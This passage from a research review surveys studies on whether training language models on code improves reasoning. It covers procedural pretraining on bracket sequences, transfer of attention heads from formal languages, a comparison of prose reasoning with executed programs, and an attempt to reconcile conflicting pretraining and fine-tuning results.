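The most extreme test removes both English and the purpose of the program from the training data. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, trained models first on sequences generated by simple rules, such as correctly nested brackets or lists with duplicates removed, and then on ordinary data.

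In one of their tests, which resembles looking up a variable, the model reads 30 markers, each followed by a value, and must then give the value for one of the markers. Training on nested brackets raised a small model's accuracy from 10% to 98%. In tests of this kind, shuffling the symbols within the best training sequences removed the benefit, so the model must have learned something from the structure of the sequences.

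The benefit extended to real text. With a little of this training at the start, larger models reached the same prediction error on English web text with 55% of the usual data, and on code with 67%. To find out which parts of the model were responsible, Jiang and colleagues kept either the trained attention layers or the trained feed-forward layers and reset the other kind to random weights. The attention layers helped more with code that had no documentation, and the feed-forward layers helped more with English. Both were important for documented code. The same abstract training can therefore help code and prose through different parts of a model, so improvement on both doesn't prove that they use the same circuit.

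Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, come closer to identifying shared components. They trained models first on formal languages, sets of symbol sequences defined by exact rules, and then on natural language. Attention heads learned in the first stage remained crucial for the models' performance on tests of natural-language syntax. This is direct evidence that a model can reuse heads learned on an abstract, code-like task to process prose. But these models learned the formal language before they had any circuits for prose, whereas Code Llama was trained on natural language first. The evidence also concerns syntax rather than entity tracking.

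### Code as a format for answers

Everything so far concerns code as training data. Code can also be a format in which a trained model works out an answer, and improvements from one use are easy to mistake for improvements from the other. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, studied only the second use. They gave six models 1,113 problems in areas such as arithmetic, sorting and route planning, and compared three ways of solving them:

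| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model reasons in prose | 17.2% |
| The model writes a program and works out the result itself | 17.4% |
| The model writes the same program and a computer runs it | 48.8% |

Writing a program made almost no difference unless a computer ran it. The program gave the right answer in 33% of cases where the model's own working did not, and the reverse happened in 1.6%. Models could often describe the right procedure but not carry it out reliably, much as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had trouble with nested function calls in Chen and colleagues' tests.

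Training on code doesn't seem to make much difference here. Qwen3-Coder got 30% right in prose and 27% when it worked through its own programs, while another coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, got 48% right both ways. GPT-5.4, a newer general model, got 43% in prose and 41% with code. Claude Opus 4.6's scores, 53% in prose and 73% with code, can't be compared directly because they cover 330 of the 350 problems for prose but only 158 for code.

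These results are compatible with code being useful for training, since a model could learn from programs how to follow a procedure and then apply that ability when writing English. Equal accuracy in the two formats doesn't show that the model uses the same components for both, because separate mechanisms could be equally unreliable.

### Whether the results fit together

The studies of training data differ in what counts as code and in what it is compared with, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether code helps reasoning.

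| Study | Stage | What counts as code | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aryabumi and colleagues | Pretraining | Programs, Markdown, CSS and HTML | Text only |
| Zhao and colleagues | Pretraining | Programs without comments | More of all the other data, including code mixed with text |
| Waheed and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Solutions to tasks in English | The same solutions, altered |
| Twist and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Solutions inside a written reply | Chat conversations |
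| Yu and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Python solutions to problems in English | The model before fine-tuning |

The results of the two pretraining studies can both be right. Aryabumi and colleagues found a gain in reasoning over a model trained on no code data at all, while Zhao and colleagues' models always had some mixed material. A limited amount of structured text may provide most of the benefit, after which adding standalone programs may improve programming but leave less room for mathematics. The tests also differed, since Aryabumi and colleagues measured reasoning in natural language and Zhao and colleagues' largest losses were in mathematics.

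Zhao and colleagues' emphasis on explanations is harder to reconcile with Waheed and colleagues' finding that plain English steps worked worst. The useful ingredient may be an explicit layout of a procedure, in any notation. Pseudocode, flowcharts, the code-like mathematics and many notebooks all have this. A list of steps in prose gives the order but shows less clearly which steps belong inside a loop or depend on a condition. No study has tested this idea by varying layout and explanation separately during pretraining. The fine-tuning results can't settle it because every model tested had already learned from code.

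The same uncertainty affects the boxes task. DeepSeek-Coder 1.5, which gained the most on changed boxes, trained on about 340 billion tokens of Markdown files, forum pages and text about code as well as on programs. Its improvement could have come from programs, explanations of programs, or both. To find out which, researchers could continue training three copies of one base model, one on programs without comments, one on explanations without programs, and one on the same amount of ordinary prose, then test each copy on the boxes task. If the copy trained on bare programs improved most, cross-model patching could show whether the improvement was in the heads the base model already used.
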